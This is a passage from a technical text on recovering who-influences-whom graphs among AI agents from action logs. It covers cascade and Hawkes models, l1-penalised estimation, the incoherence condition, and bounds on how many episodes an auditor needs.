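B's rate falls steadily and reaches zero at λ = 2.4, while A's rate stays constant until then. The penalty removes B first because A acted before all four of D's actions and B before only two. As λ grows, differences in waiting time matter less, and whether a candidate keeps a nonzero rate comes to depend on how many of D's actions it preceded.

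The algorithm gives the same answer. At λ = 3, with a step size of 0.02 and all three rates starting at 0.2, C's gradient is (16 − 1/0.4)/5 = 2.7, so its first update is 0.2 − 0.054 − 0.06 = 0.086. The rates then change as follows:

| Updates completed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.126 | 0.152 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.113 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.106 | 0.043 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.124 | 0.003 | 0 |
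| 10 | 0.127 | 0 | 0 |

After that only A's rate moves, settling at 4/31, or 0.129.

These five episodes can't show whether removing B was correct. They might occur if A prompts both B and D, and B happens to go first. They would look much the same if B prompts D within a minute and A prompts D more slowly. If B acted first in a sixth episode and D then did nothing for ten minutes, B's waiting time would rise from 2 to 12 minutes and its rate would be zero even without a penalty.

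A's arrow, however, stays in the graph at any penalty. Raising λ shrinks its rate but never to zero, because A is the only candidate that acted before D in episode 3 and the model requires a cause. For the same reason, the fit gives at least one parent to any agent that ever acts after a candidate has acted. An auditor may therefore learn something from which candidate the fit chose as D's parent, but not from the fact that D has a parent, since the model assumed that from the start.

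An estimated rate of zero can also mean that the log contains no evidence about a candidate. Suppose a fourth candidate, E, never acted in any of the five episodes. The log would be equally probable whatever E's rate was, so any penalty would set that rate to zero. The output would show the same zero for C, even though D ignored C for ten minutes in episode 5. A report that lists absent arrows should give each candidate's waiting time and the number of D's actions that the candidate preceded.

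### What the model assumes

Some of the model's assumptions are already visible in this example. The full list, drawn from the 2011 and 2016 papers, is demanding:

- Every action after the source's comes from an agent in the log.
- The log contains every action during the observation period.
- Exactly one agent starts each episode.
- Episodes are independent, so nothing an agent did or learned in one affects the next.
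- Each agent acts at most once per episode. If it acts again, the analyst keeps only the first time.
- An agent that has acted can go on influencing others until the episode ends.
- The delays on different arrows are independent, and the graph and its rates stay the same throughout.

An agent with persistent memory carries information from one episode into the next, and a team that an operator starts all at once has several sources. The limit of one action per episode seems especially restrictive, because most agents act many times in any stretch of work. Two related models relax some of these assumptions.

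### When agents act in rounds

Some agents take turns. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, for example, agents emit messages in numbered rounds. A log of such a system has no meaningful delays shorter than a round, so a model in continuous time is a poor match. Pouget-Abadie and Horel (2015), in *Inferring Graphs from Cascades*, define a family of models for this case, which they call generalised linear cascades. Let X_i be 1 if agent i is active in the present round and 0 otherwise. The probability that agent j becomes active in the next round is

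f(θ_1j X_1 + θ_2j X_2 + …),

where θ_ij is the strength of the arrow from i to j, and f is a function that turns the total into a probability.

The choice of f determines how j responds to its parents. In the independent cascade model, each active parent gets one chance to prompt j, and f(z) = 1 − e^(−z). If two active parents each succeed half the time, j becomes active with probability 0.75. In the voter model, j copies one of its parents at random, so f(z) = z and the strengths sum to 1. Agents in this model can switch back and forth between active and inactive. A logistic f is close to a threshold rule, where j is unlikely to become active until enough of its parents are.

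Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied how language model agents decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of their contacts had shared it. When the fraction of contacts sharing was the same, an agent's response still depended on how many contacts it had and on the post. This is evidence against a voter model with equal weights, in which only the fraction matters. The dependence on the post is also hard to capture in any model with a single strength per arrow, so an auditor with enough data might fit each topic separately.

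The estimation is much as before, with one l1-penalised fit per agent. Pouget-Abadie and Horel treat each round in which an agent could still become active as a separate measurement, and they allow several agents to start an episode together. They point out that an analyst cannot split such an episode into one per starting agent, because the log does not show which starting agent led to which later actions.

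The discrete model also covers continuous logs with rough timestamps. If delays are exponential and the analyst groups the times into bins of width w, the result is a generalised linear cascade with f(z) = 1 − e^(−wz). An arrow with a rate of 0.25 per minute has a 22 per cent chance of taking effect in each one-minute bin. However, the model cannot attribute one agent's action to another agent's action in the same bin. On the OpenAI board, a one-minute bin would have contained about nine new messages or files on average, so binning would have prevented many ordering errors but hidden any fast replies.

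### When agents act again and again

For agents that act repeatedly, the usual choice is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The rate at which agent i acts at time t is

μ_i + Σ α_ji e^(−β(t − s)),

where the sum runs over every earlier event, j is the agent that produced it and s is its time. The background rate μ_i covers what i does unprompted. Each event by j adds α_ji to i's rate at once, and the effect then fades at speed β. If an event by A adds 0.3 per minute to B's rate and the effect fades at 0.5 per minute, each event by A directly causes 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 extra events by B on average.

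A Hawkes model can be fitted to one long stream of events without dividing it into episodes. It also doesn't require a logged cause for every action, although a constant background rate is a crude substitute for everything outside the log. The sum includes agent i's own past events because agents tend to act in bursts, and a model without self-excitation would have to attribute those bursts to other agents.

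The main l1 theory comes from *Lasso and probabilistic inequalities for multivariate point processes* (Hansen, Reynaud-Bouret and Rivoirard, 2015), which was written with neuron recordings in mind. Its model lets the effect of an event follow a flexible curve instead of a fixed exponential, and lets an event lower another unit's rate. For example, an agent could lower the others' rates by claiming a task, which they then leave alone. The method minimises a squared-error criterion instead of a likelihood. It computes a separate penalty weight for each coefficient from the data, with larger weights where random fluctuations are larger.

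Their theorem gives a weaker guarantee than the one for cascades. It bounds the distance between the estimated and true event rates, with high probability, but does not guarantee that the estimated graph has every true arrow and no false ones. A fit can forecast well and still contain a few false arrows. Because shrinkage makes penalised estimates too small, Hansen and colleagues use the penalised fit only to choose which coefficients to keep, then estimate those again without a penalty. In the example above, the penalty had reduced A's rate to 0.129. Fitting A alone without a penalty gives 0.25, which is an average delay of four minutes instead of nearly eight.

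Researchers have started to use Hawkes processes in agent simulations, though mostly to generate behaviour. *HawkesLLM* (Deng, Ye and Xie, 2026) sorts the outlets behind 248 news items about the Artemis II moon mission into five categories and fits a Hawkes process with a shrinkage penalty. The fitted process determines when each of five simulated agents writes and which earlier texts it sees. The fit has 25 influence strengths and five background rates, which is a lot to estimate from 248 events. With the best-fitting decay rate for influence, each burst of activity would also have triggered more activity without limit, so the paper uses a slower decay that keeps the process stable.

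When Deng and colleagues used the Hawkes fit to choose three earlier texts for each prompt, the simulated headlines had an average similarity of 0.636 to real ones, compared with 0.621 when they chose the texts at random. The difference is small and comes from a single news story. The fitted influences are also between categories of news outlet, so the experiment does not show whether a Hawkes fit can recover influence among agents from the agents' own log.

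*Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) describes a simulation of office email in which a Hawkes process sets when each agent becomes active. The developers set all influence between agents to zero in this process, keeping only each agent's effect on itself, and found that this worked well enough. The agents still influence each other by reading and answering messages, but this influence acts through what they write once they are active. An auditor who treated becoming active as the event would find no arrows between these agents, no matter how long the log was.

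## The incoherence condition: when a bystander looks like an influencer

In the five-episode log, the fit dropped agent C at once and kept B until the penalty was fairly large. Whether it was right about either agent depends on the system that produced the log. Daneshmand and colleagues give conditions under which the fit gets every arrow into D right, given a large enough log. The one that seems most likely to fail among agents concerns bystanders, which are agents that act before D without influencing it. A bystander that acts whenever D's parents do can look like one of them, and in some systems more data does not fix this.

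### What the condition measures

The condition uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the misfit, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the rates move away from their best values. For exponential delays, the formulas of Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues give it a simple form. The entry for candidates j and k is an average over episodes, in which an episode contributes

1/h² if D acted and both j and k had acted before it, and 0 otherwise.

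As before, h is the combined rate of the candidates that acted before D. Q is the expected value of this matrix at the true rates, where only true parents contribute to h. Each entry of Q measures how often a pair of candidates both act before D, with extra weight on the occasions when only weak parents had acted.

The block Q(parents, parents) measures how often D's true parents precede D together. The block Q(non-parents, parents) measures how often each bystander does so alongside each parent. The incoherence condition is

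largest absolute row sum of Q(non-parents, parents) × Q(parents, parents)⁻¹ ≤ 1 − ε

for some ε above 0 and at most 1. The product has a row for each bystander and a column for each parent. The numbers in a row are the weights that best predict, from which parents had acted before D, whether the bystander had acted too. If their absolute sizes add up to 1 or more, the condition fails. The largest ε that satisfies the inequality is the incoherence margin.

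With a single parent, the inverse is a division and the weights 1/h² cancel. The row for a bystander is then the share of D's actions that the bystander preceded, leaving out episodes that D started. The margin is the smallest share, across all bystanders, of D's actions that came before the bystander had done anything. The bystander cannot have caused those actions, so they are the evidence that clears it.

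Q measures how often agents appear together, not their correlation. An agent that joins nearly every episode early will precede nearly all of D's actions, so it leaves a small margin even if its timing has no special connection with D's.

The companion dependency condition concerns only the parents. It requires the eigenvalues of Q(parents, parents), which measure how strongly the misfit curves in different directions, to lie between two positive constants, C_min and C_max. Suppose two parents, A and B, nearly always act within a second of each other. Raising A's rate and lowering B's by the same amount then hardly changes the fit, so the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero. An auditor can tell from the log that the pair influences D, but can learn little about how the influence is divided between them. According to Daneshmand and colleagues, the lower bound holds if every agent upstream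 of D starts some of the episodes. Their theorem also requires two conditions on smoothness and boundedness, which the exponential, power-law and Rayleigh delays satisfy.

### An orchestrator with two workers

The first example is a star, in which an orchestrator starts two workers, i and j, that do not influence each other. The auditor wants to find the parents of i. The only true parent is the orchestrator, and j is the bystander.

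With exponential delays and a long observation window, j acts before i with probability rate_j / (rate_i + rate_j), where the rates are those of the arrows from the orchestrator. The condition therefore holds for any ε up to

rate_i / (rate_i + rate_j).

| Rate of i | Rate of j | Share of i's actions that j precedes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

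If the rates are per minute, the last row describes one worker that takes a minute on average and another that usually responds within a second. The fast worker precedes the slow one 99 times in 100, so only one in a hundred of the slow worker's actions is evidence against an arrow from the fast worker to the slow one. If the auditor studies the fast worker instead, the slow one is the bystander and the margin is 0.99. The hard cases are slow agents among fast ones, such as an agent that waits for a long computation or for human approval.

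A shorter window increases the margin, because it keeps only i's quickest responses, which j had less time to precede. For a window of length T, the margin is

rate_i / (rate_i + rate_j) × (1 − e^(−(rate_i + rate_j)T)) / (1 − e^(−rate_i × T)).

Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues print the inequality for this case with a plus sign where the derivation gives a minus, but their long-window limit is correct. With rates of 1 and 9 per minute, cutting the log off one minute after the orchestrator acts raises the margin from 0.10 to 0.16, and cutting it off after six seconds raises it to 0.66. But i acts within six seconds in fewer than 10 per cent of these episodes, so the auditor would discard most of the evidence for the true arrow as well.

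### A pipeline of four agents

The second example is a chain, such as a planner, a researcher, a writer and a publisher, in which agent 0 prompts agent 1, agent 1 prompts agent 2, and agent 2 prompts agent 3. The agent under study is agent 3, whose only parent is agent 2. With a long window, every agent downstream of the starting point eventually acts, and the delays no longer affect the condition.

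The result depends on where episodes start. If agent 2 starts one, neither bystander acts before agent 3. If agent 1 starts it, agent 1 does, and if agent 0 starts it, both do. Writing P_0, P_1 and P_2 for the shares of episodes that each agent starts, agent 1 precedes a fraction

(P_0 + P_1) / (P_0 + P_1 + P_2)

of agent 3's actions. Agent 0 never precedes more than that. The margin is therefore P_2 / (P_0 + P_1 + P_2), the share of these episodes that the true parent starts. If the three agents start equally many, it is 1/3. If agent 0 starts 90 per cent and the other two 5 per cent each, it is 0.05. And if agent 0 starts them all, both bystanders precede every one of agent 3's actions, and the condition fails for every positive ε.

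That last case is how pipelines normally run, because the planner's job is to start the work. An auditor could make the condition hold by choosing where episodes start, but not by working from the log alone.

### Where the margin enters the proof

The proof of exact recovery uses a technique known as the primal-dual witness. It constructs a solution with the right arrows and then checks that this solution is the one the penalised fit would find:

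1. Fit D's rates using only the true parents, with the penalty. Nobody could do this in practice, but it is allowed in a proof.
2. Set the rate of every non-parent to zero.
3. Check that the full problem, with all the candidates back in it, would leave those rates at zero.

The first step, which needs the dependency condition, must give every true parent a positive rate. The penalty shrinks the rates, so Daneshmand and colleagues require the weakest true rate to be at least 6√d × λ / C_min, where d is the in-degree.

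In the third step, a non-parent stays at zero if the data's pull on its rate is weaker than the penalty λ. The penalty itself causes some of that pull. It shrinks the parents' fitted rates below their true values, so the parents account for less of D's actions than they should, and any bystander that usually appears with them can make up the shortfall. This part of the pull, as a fraction of λ, is at most the bystander's row sum, which the incoherence condition limits to 1 − ε.

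Random variation in the log adds to the pull, and so does the error from treating the misfit as a quadratic function. With enough episodes and a suitable λ, each adds at most ε/4. The total is

(1 − ε) + ε/4 + ε/4 = 1 − ε/2,

which is below 1, so every bystander stays out. The margin is thus an allowance for everything the log gets wrong by chance.

In the star, the first part of the pull is exactly λ times the share of i's actions that j precedes. At a share of 0.99, only 1 per cent of the penalty is left to keep j out of the graph. The theorem therefore requires a larger penalty, with a minimum proportional to (2 − ε)/ε. For the same number of episodes, lowering the margin ε from 0.5 to 0.01 multiplies this minimum by 66. A penalty that large may also remove the true parent, and the alternative is to use a longer log.

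### A bystander that more data will not remove

When D has several parents, a bystander can be associated with all of them, so its row sum can exceed 1. For example, suppose two planners, A and B, each start half of the episodes. Worker D responds to the active planner at a rate of 1 per minute, and monitor M responds at 9 per minute without influencing D. M precedes 90 per cent of D's actions in each planner's episodes, so both entries in its row are 0.9 and the row sum is 1.8.

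With unlimited data, we can solve the penalised fit exactly. Each planner gets the rate 0.1/(0.1 + λ), and the monitor gets 0.9/(0.9 + λ) − 0.1/(0.1 + λ).

| λ (minutes) | Rate from each planner | Rate from the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.080 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.476 |

The true rates are 1 for each planner and 0 for the monitor, but the fit includes an arrow from the monitor at every positive penalty. The l1 penalty causes this error because explaining D's actions through the planners takes two arrows, whereas a single arrow from the monitor accounts for 90 per cent of the actions in both kinds of episode and incurs half the penalty. As the penalty grows, the fit attributes less influence to the planners and more to the monitor, until the monitor appears to be the strongest influence on D.

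Removing the penalty does not give exact recovery either. The monitor's estimated rate then tends to zero as the log grows, but at any finite length, chance variation makes it slightly positive about half the time. This is compatible with Daneshmand and colleagues' proof that the unpenalised estimator is consistent when every upstream agent starts some episodes. Consistency means that the estimated rates approach the true ones, so a false arrow can become very weak without disappearing.

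Agents that log, summarise or check others' work typically respond quickly to everyone. An auditor should be suspicious of a graph in which such an agent influences the whole team.

### A failed condition and a correct answer

The incoherence condition is sufficient for recovery, but it is not necessary. Take the pipeline again, with agent 0 starting every episode, so that the condition fails completely. The agents always act in the order 0, 1, 2, 3. Let w_0, w_1 and w_2 be the average times from each candidate's action to agent 3's, and a_0, a_1 and a_2 the rates to estimate. With exponential delays and a long window, the fit minimises

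(w_0 + λ)a_0 + (w_1 + λ)a_1 + (w_2 + λ)a_2 − log(a_0 + a_1 + a_2).

The logarithm depends only on the sum of the rates, so for any given sum, the loss is lowest when the candidate with the shortest average wait gets all of it. That candidate is agent 2, which always acts last before agent 3. Its estimated rate is 1/(w_2 + λ), and the other two are exactly zero. If every delay averages four minutes, the expected waits are 12, 8 and 4 minutes, and agent 2's rate is 0.25 without a penalty or 0.2 at λ = 1. Since the order is the same every time, a single complete episode is enough to identify the right parent.

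The condition misses this because it depends only on which agents appear together, while the likelihood also depends on waiting time. At the true rates, the data lower a non-parent's rate in proportion to the average time it spends waiting while none of D's parents has acted. In the pipeline, that time is four minutes for agent 1 and eight for agent 0. This downward effect does not shrink with λ, so it easily outweighs the upward effect of penalising the parent. The waiting time is zero for the monitor M, because a planner has always acted before it. It is also zero for worker j in the star. The incoherence condition therefore matters most for bystanders that act only after one of D's parents has acted.

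The correct answer for the pipeline depends on the delay model, however, so it gives an auditor only limited reassurance. Suppose agent 1 prompts both 2 and 3, agent 2 always responds within a minute, and agent 3 never responds in less than ten. The log again shows 0, 1, 2, 3 every time, and the exponential fit again picks agent 2 as agent 3's parent, this time wrongly. If agent 3's delays were exponential, it would sometimes act before agent 2, and those episodes would expose the mistake.

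### How close the condition is to necessary in regression

The condition comes from research on the lasso, linear regression with an l1 penalty. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, call it the irrepresentable condition because the relevant variables must not "represent" an irrelevant one too well. For a fixed number of variables and a growing sample, they prove that a strict version is enough for the lasso to select the right variables with the right signs. They also prove that if a slightly weaker version fails, no penalty achieves this reliably, even one chosen to suit the sample.

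In their simplest example, an irrelevant third variable equals two-thirds of the first relevant variable plus two-thirds of the second, plus noise, so the row sum is 4/3. With true coefficients of 2 and 3, the lasso picks up the irrelevant variable first and never drops it. With coefficients of −2 and 3, the two contributions cancel, and the lasso selects the right model with a suitable penalty. Transmission rates are never negative, so the rates themselves cannot cancel in this way. The monitor with two planners is an example of the same failure in a cascade model.

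Wainwright (2006), *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, shows that for a given set of measurements, noise and penalty, the lasso has a solution with the right pattern of signs if and only if two inequalities hold. Without noise, the first inequality reduces to a signed form of the incoherence condition, and Wainwright remarks that if the criterion fails in that case, "there is little hope of succeeding in the presence of noise". The published version, Wainwright (2009), *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery*, is mainly about how the required number of observations depends on the numbers of variables and relevant variables. Zhao and Yu show what happens in the long run with few variables, and say that they found it difficult to prove that the condition was necessary when the number of variables grows. Wainwright's criterion applies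 to data sets of any size, but checking it requires knowing the noise and the true coefficients.

Neither proof covers the cascade likelihood, and the pipeline shows that the incoherence condition is not always nearly necessary there. It does seem to be nearly necessary for bystanders that never wait alone, provided the row sum keeps its signs. Because rates cannot be negative, the absolute row sum is sometimes stricter than it needs to be.

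Zhao and Yu also tested how often the condition holds by generating random correlation matrices. With 32 variables, it held in 83 per cent of cases when 4 were relevant, 22 per cent when 8 were, and 1.3 per cent when 16 were. The condition could easily hold less often in agent logs than in random matrices, because agents share schedules. Still, the trend is a reason to trust the method more for agents with one or two parents than for agents with ten.

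### Thresholding under a weaker condition

Zhao and Yu attribute the lasso's failures to shrinking coefficients too much, which lets correlated irrelevant variables compensate. This suggests using a light penalty, accepting some weak false arrows, and then deleting every arrow whose rate is below a threshold. In the example with two planners, a penalty of 0.01 gives a rate of 0.909 for each planner and 0.080 for the monitor, so any threshold between 0.08 and 0.9 gives the correct graph. At a penalty of 0.5, the monitor's rate is higher than the planners', so no threshold can remove the monitor's arrow and keep theirs.

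Pouget-Abadie and Horel prove a guarantee of this kind for agents that act in rounds. In place of incoherence they assume the restricted eigenvalue condition. For every vector x of changes to the rates in which the changes to non-parents total at most three times the changes to parents, in absolute size, the Hessian H must satisfy

xᵀHx ≥ γ × (sum of the squares of x)

for some positive γ. In other words, no change of this kind can leave the fit almost as good as before. The planner example has 1.8 where incoherence requires less than 1, but it passes this test, because the smallest eigenvalue of its whole matrix is about 0.033.

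With enough measurements, the condition bounds the distance between the estimated and true strengths. Thresholding at a level η then gives no false parents and finds every parent whose strength exceeds η by a chosen tolerance. The guarantee degrades gradually if an agent has a few strong parents and many weak ones, which is probably more realistic than a strict division into parents and non-parents.

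*On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso* (Van de Geer and Bühlmann, 2009) shows that the restricted eigenvalue condition implies a still weaker one, compatibility, which is enough for accurate estimates, whereas the irrepresentable condition is "essentially necessary" for the lasso alone to select the right variables. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016), a review of the same conditions, notes that the irrepresentable condition also implies compatibility, and that exact selection requires the true coefficients to exceed a minimum size. Weak influences are therefore a problem under either approach.

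Thresholding makes this requirement explicit, because the auditor can't choose η without knowing how weak a real influence could be. In simulations, Pouget-Abadie and Horel drew the true strengths from between 0.2 and 0.7 and kept arrows estimated above 0.1. An auditor rarely knows such a range. The result also assumes that the response model is correct, and it covers exponential delays only after the auditor has grouped the times into bins. Because γ is small here, the auditor may need many measurements.

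### Whether an auditor can check the condition

To compute the incoherence margin, an auditor needs D's true parents, their rates and the distribution of starting agents. Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that all of these are unknown when someone is inferring a network. The obvious substitute is to fit a graph, treat its arrows and rates as true, and compute the margin from the log.

In the five-episode log, the incoherence margin depends heavily on the fitted graph, which changes with the penalty the auditor chooses. At a penalty of 3, A is D's only parent. A preceded all four of D's actions, B preceded two and C one, so the row sums are 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C, and the margin is 0.5. At a penalty of 1, D has two parents, A and B, and C is the only bystander. C preceded one of the two actions that followed A but not B, and neither of the two that followed both. Its row is therefore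 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The absolute row sum is 1, so the margin is zero, but the signed sum is zero, which comfortably meets the condition for non-negative rates.

A more serious problem is that the check tests only agents that the fit has left out. In the example with two planners, the fit wrongly includes the monitor as a parent, so the monitor is never tested as a bystander and the wrong graph passes. A good result therefore shows only that the graph is consistent with the conditions for finding it. As the pipeline shows, a bad result does not prove the graph wrong, but it does identify an absent agent that is hard to distinguish from the reported parents using the log. An auditor could name that agent in the findings as an alternative explanation.

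In a small team, an auditor could also repeat the calculation for every plausible set of parents. With 40 agents and at most three parents for D, there are 9,919 possible sets, few enough for a computer to fit the rates for each. If the margin is large enough for every set that explains the log reasonably well, the conclusion no longer depends on a single fitted graph, though it still depends on the three-parent limit and the delay model. This isn't practical with 1,200 agents and five parents, because there are about 20 trillion sets.

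The restricted eigenvalue condition is somewhat easier to check. For exponential delays, it holds for any set of parents if the whole matrix Q has no zero eigenvalue. An auditor can test the log's version of this condition without knowing any rates. The auditor makes a table with a row for each of D's actions and a column for each candidate, marks which candidates had acted before each action, and checks that no column is a weighted sum of the others. The five-episode log, with four actions by D and three candidates, passes. The size of γ still depends on the true rates, and the test can succeed only if D has acted at least as many times as there are candidates, which is at least 1,199 times for one agent among 1,200.

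## How many episodes are needed

Even when the incoherence condition holds, the fit needs a long enough log. Daneshmand and colleagues prove how long is enough. Take one agent D with d parents among p candidates. With a suitable penalty, the fit finds every true parent and no false one, with high probability, if the number of episodes n exceeds

L × d³ × log p,

where the logarithm is natural. If the incoherence and dependency conditions also hold for the matrix Q computed from the log itself, and not only for its expected value, d² can replace d³. The constant L does not depend on n, p or d. It does depend on the incoherence margin, the weakest transmission rate and how often D's parents take part in episodes.

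At the smallest penalty the theorem allows, the chance that random variation exceeds the proof's allowance is at most 2/p for each agent, where p is the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, that is 0.2 per cent. Summed over 1,000 agents, the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing. For the whole graph, Daneshmand and colleagues therefore replace log p with 2 log N, where N is the number of agents, which makes the required action log about twice as long.

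### Where the logarithm and the powers of d come from

The logarithm comes from the number of bystanders. The chance that luck alone makes a particular bystander look like a parent falls exponentially with the number of episodes n, roughly as e^(−cn) for some constant c. The chance that this happens to at least one of p candidates is at most p × e^(−cn), and keeping that small takes about (log p)/c episodes. Ten times as many candidates therefore requires only a fixed number of extra episodes.

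The powers of d come from different parts of the proof:

- **d, from keeping the weakest parent.** The fitted rates of the d parents can together be wrong by up to 3√d × λ/C_min, and the weakest true rate must be at least twice that. Since λ shrinks as √(log p / n), this takes a number of episodes proportional to d log p.
- **d², from the curvature of the misfit.** The proof treats the misfit as a quadratic function. The error from doing so grows with the square of the error in the rates, so with dλ², and it has to stay below a fixed fraction of λ. That forces λ to shrink as 1/d, which takes d² log p episodes.
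- **d³, from estimating the incoherence condition.** A bystander's row has d entries, and their errors add up. The proof loses another factor of √d in converting between two measures of a matrix's size. Each entry must therefore be accurate to about d^(−3/2), and because the error in an average shrinks as 1/√n, this takes d³ episodes.

The d² version of the theorem assumes a condition that the d³ step would have proved, and an auditor cannot verify that condition without knowing D's true parents. The d³ requirement may also be partly an artefact of the proof, since nobody has shown that any method needs that many episodes.

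### Agents are cheap and parents are expensive

Going from 100 agents to a million raises log N from 4.6 to 13.8, which only triples the requirement. Going from 3 parents to 50 multiplies d³ by about 4,600. The factor would be 278 if the true requirement grew as d², and 17 if it grew as d.

The same arithmetic limits how much an auditor gains by ruling out candidates. In *Finding the Graph of Epidemic Cascades*, Netrapalli and Sanghavi (2012) studied contagion that spreads in rounds. They showed that if we know a set of agents containing all of D's parents, the number of episodes needed for D depends on the size of that set instead of the size of the network. Suppose a complete record of reads narrows D's candidates from 1,200 to 30. The logarithm falls from 7.1 to 3.4, so removing 97 per cent of the candidates reduces the number of episodes needed by only about half. The removal probably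 helps more by improving the incoherence margin, if one of the excluded agents was a fast monitor that usually acted before D.

### Other upper bounds, and a lower bound for every method

Netrapalli and Sanghavi count the times D acts, which can be far fewer than the episodes in the log. They prove that about d² log N actions by D are enough for maximum likelihood followed by thresholding. If D acts in one episode in a hundred, the log needs a hundred times that many episodes. They also assume that the probabilities on the arrows into any agent sum to less than 1, so that contagion dies out quickly. An orchestrator whose workers always respond violates this assumption.

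*Trace Complexity of Network Inference* (Abrahao, Chierichetti and colleagues, 2013) describes a much simpler method, First-Edge, which draws a link between the first two agents in each episode and ignores the rest. If one agent started the episode and the log is complete, the second agent must have responded to the first, whatever the distribution of delays. The third could have responded to either. If every agent is equally likely to start an episode, finding the whole graph this way takes about N × d × log N episodes, where d is the largest number of links any agent has.

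Abrahao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can do much better. Their example compares a group in which every agent is linked to every other with the same group minus one link. The order in which agents act is almost equally random in both, so telling them apart takes a great many episodes. If most agents in the network are outside this group, most episodes also start outside it and contain no information about the missing link.

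This is consistent with the theorem of Daneshmand and colleagues, even though N appears there only in a logarithm, because their constant L contains C_min, an average over all episodes. If D's parents take part in a smaller share of episodes as the system grows, C_min falls and L rises. An auditor should therefore count the episodes in which at least one of D's candidate parents acted, and ignore the total length of the log.

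Pouget-Abadie and Horel's guarantee requires only about d log N observations if the restricted eigenvalue condition holds in the logged data, or d² log N if it holds only in expectation. They count each round as an observation, so an episode that lasts three rounds can supply up to three. Very few episodes in their simulations lasted more than three rounds, so counting episodes instead would change the number by a small factor. The difference could be larger for agents that talk for fifty rounds.

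The lower bound to set against these results comes from Park and Honorio (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Recovery of Diffusion Network Structures*. They consider a simple network with two layers, in which candidates either act or stay silent and D then either responds or doesn't. If the number of episodes is no more than

(d log p − d log d − 2 log 2) / (2 log(1/θ)),

any method picks the wrong set of parents at least half the time. Here θ is the probability that D acts through a separate, known source. With d = 3, p = 1,000 and θ = 0.5, the limit is 11 episodes.

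A counting argument gives a similar result. There are about 166 million ways to choose 3 parents from 1,000 candidates, and each episode in this network provides one yes-or-no answer about D. Twenty-seven answers can form only 134 million different patterns, so even an ideal method needs at least 28 episodes to be right every time. Lower bounds of this kind have the form d log(p/d) because that is roughly the logarithm of the number of possible parent sets.

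The last column below ignores all constants, so it is useful only for comparing the formulas.

| Result | Setting | Counts | Order | At d = 3, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daneshmand and colleagues | continuous time, incoherence | episodes | d³ log N | 187 |
| The same, with the conditions met in the log | continuous time | episodes | d² log N | 62 |
| Netrapalli and Sanghavi | rounds, contagion dies out | times D acts | d² log N | 62 |
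| Abrahao and colleagues | continuous time, random starting agent | episodes | N d log N | 20,700 |
| Pouget-Abadie and Horel | rounds, restricted eigenvalue | rounds in which D could act | d log N | 21 |
| Park and Honorio | lower bound for any method | episodes | d log N | 21 |

Park and Honorio conclude that the method of Pouget-Abadie and Horel is optimal when time is divided into rounds. They prove a lower bound of the same order for continuous time, but leave open whether any method achieves it.

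An auditor who wants less than the full graph may need fewer episodes. Abrahao and colleagues show that about N episodes are enough to estimate how many agents have one link, two links and so on. If every link has the same rate, an agent with ten links waits on average a tenth as long for its first response as an agent with one. The auditor could therefore find that a few agents have far more links than the rest, which is some evidence of coordination, well before being able to tell whom those agents influence.

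### Noise, loops and interventions

These theorems assume accurate times. *Learning Graphs from Noisy Epidemic Cascades* (2019) gives a guarantee for noisy data, but the number of episodes it requires grows as N log N for N agents. The proof relies on episodes in which two linked agents act while certain others stay silent, and these can be rare in a large network. With 1,000 agents, at most three links per agent, links that take effect between 20 and 50 per cent of the time, and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 3.1 million episodes.

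The more recent results I would put beside the 2014 theorem extend it in other directions without changing the number of episodes it calls for. *Inferring Diffusion Structures of Heterogeneous Network Cascade* (2025) considers logs that mix episodes from different influence graphs, as might happen if agents listen to different colleagues for different kinds of work. In its simulations, recovery improved with more episodes however much the graphs overlapped. For a fixed number of episodes, more overlap made the arrows easier to find but their strengths harder to estimate.

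Agents that reply to each other form loops, where A influences B and B influences A. *The Statistical Cost of Causal Discovery with Feedback* (2026) proves a lower bound for a linear model with such loops, proportional to

s log(ep/s) + d log(ep/d),

where s is the size of the largest group whose members all influence one another, directly or through others, and e is about 2.718. For 1,000 agents, a loop of ten and three outside parents, the terms are 56 and 20. Working out who belongs to the loop accounts for most of the cost. The model is not a cascade, but the same difficulty probably arises in logs of agents in conversation.

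Interventions remove the dependence on d. In *Causal Discovery in Action* (2026), an experimenter blocks one agent at a time and sees which others stop acting. This works for chain reactions in which blocking an agent always stops everything downstream of it. The number of runs needed per blocked agent is

(log(N(N − 1)) + log(1/δ)) / q,

where δ is the acceptable chance of error and q is the smallest probability that an unaffected agent acts anyway. For 40 agents, δ = 0.05 and q = 0.1, that is 104 runs per agent, or 4,160 in total. These runs reveal everyone downstream of each agent, without separating direct from indirect influence.

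### Putting numbers into the bound

Most of these results hide their constants. Daneshmand and colleagues write out a sufficient number of episodes for the d² version:

288² × k₃² × ((2 − ε)/ε)⁴ × d² log p / C_min⁴ + (48 × k₃ × (2 − ε) / (ε × C_min × α_min))² × d log p.

Here ε is the incoherence margin, α_min is the weakest true rate, and k₃ is the largest amount by which one episode can change the slope of the misfit. For example, if k₃ = 1, ε, C_min and α_min are all 0.5, and D has 3 parents among 1,000 candidates, then the first term is about 6.7 billion and the second about 6.9 million. The order d² log p is only 62, so the constants contribute a factor of more than 100 million.

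The margin enters the first term through the fourth power of (2 − ε)/ε. The stars and pipelines used earlier to illustrate incoherence give the following values:

| System | Margin ε | ((2 − ε)/ε)⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with two equally fast workers | 0.50 | 81 |
| Pipeline in which three agents start equally many episodes | 0.33 | 625 |
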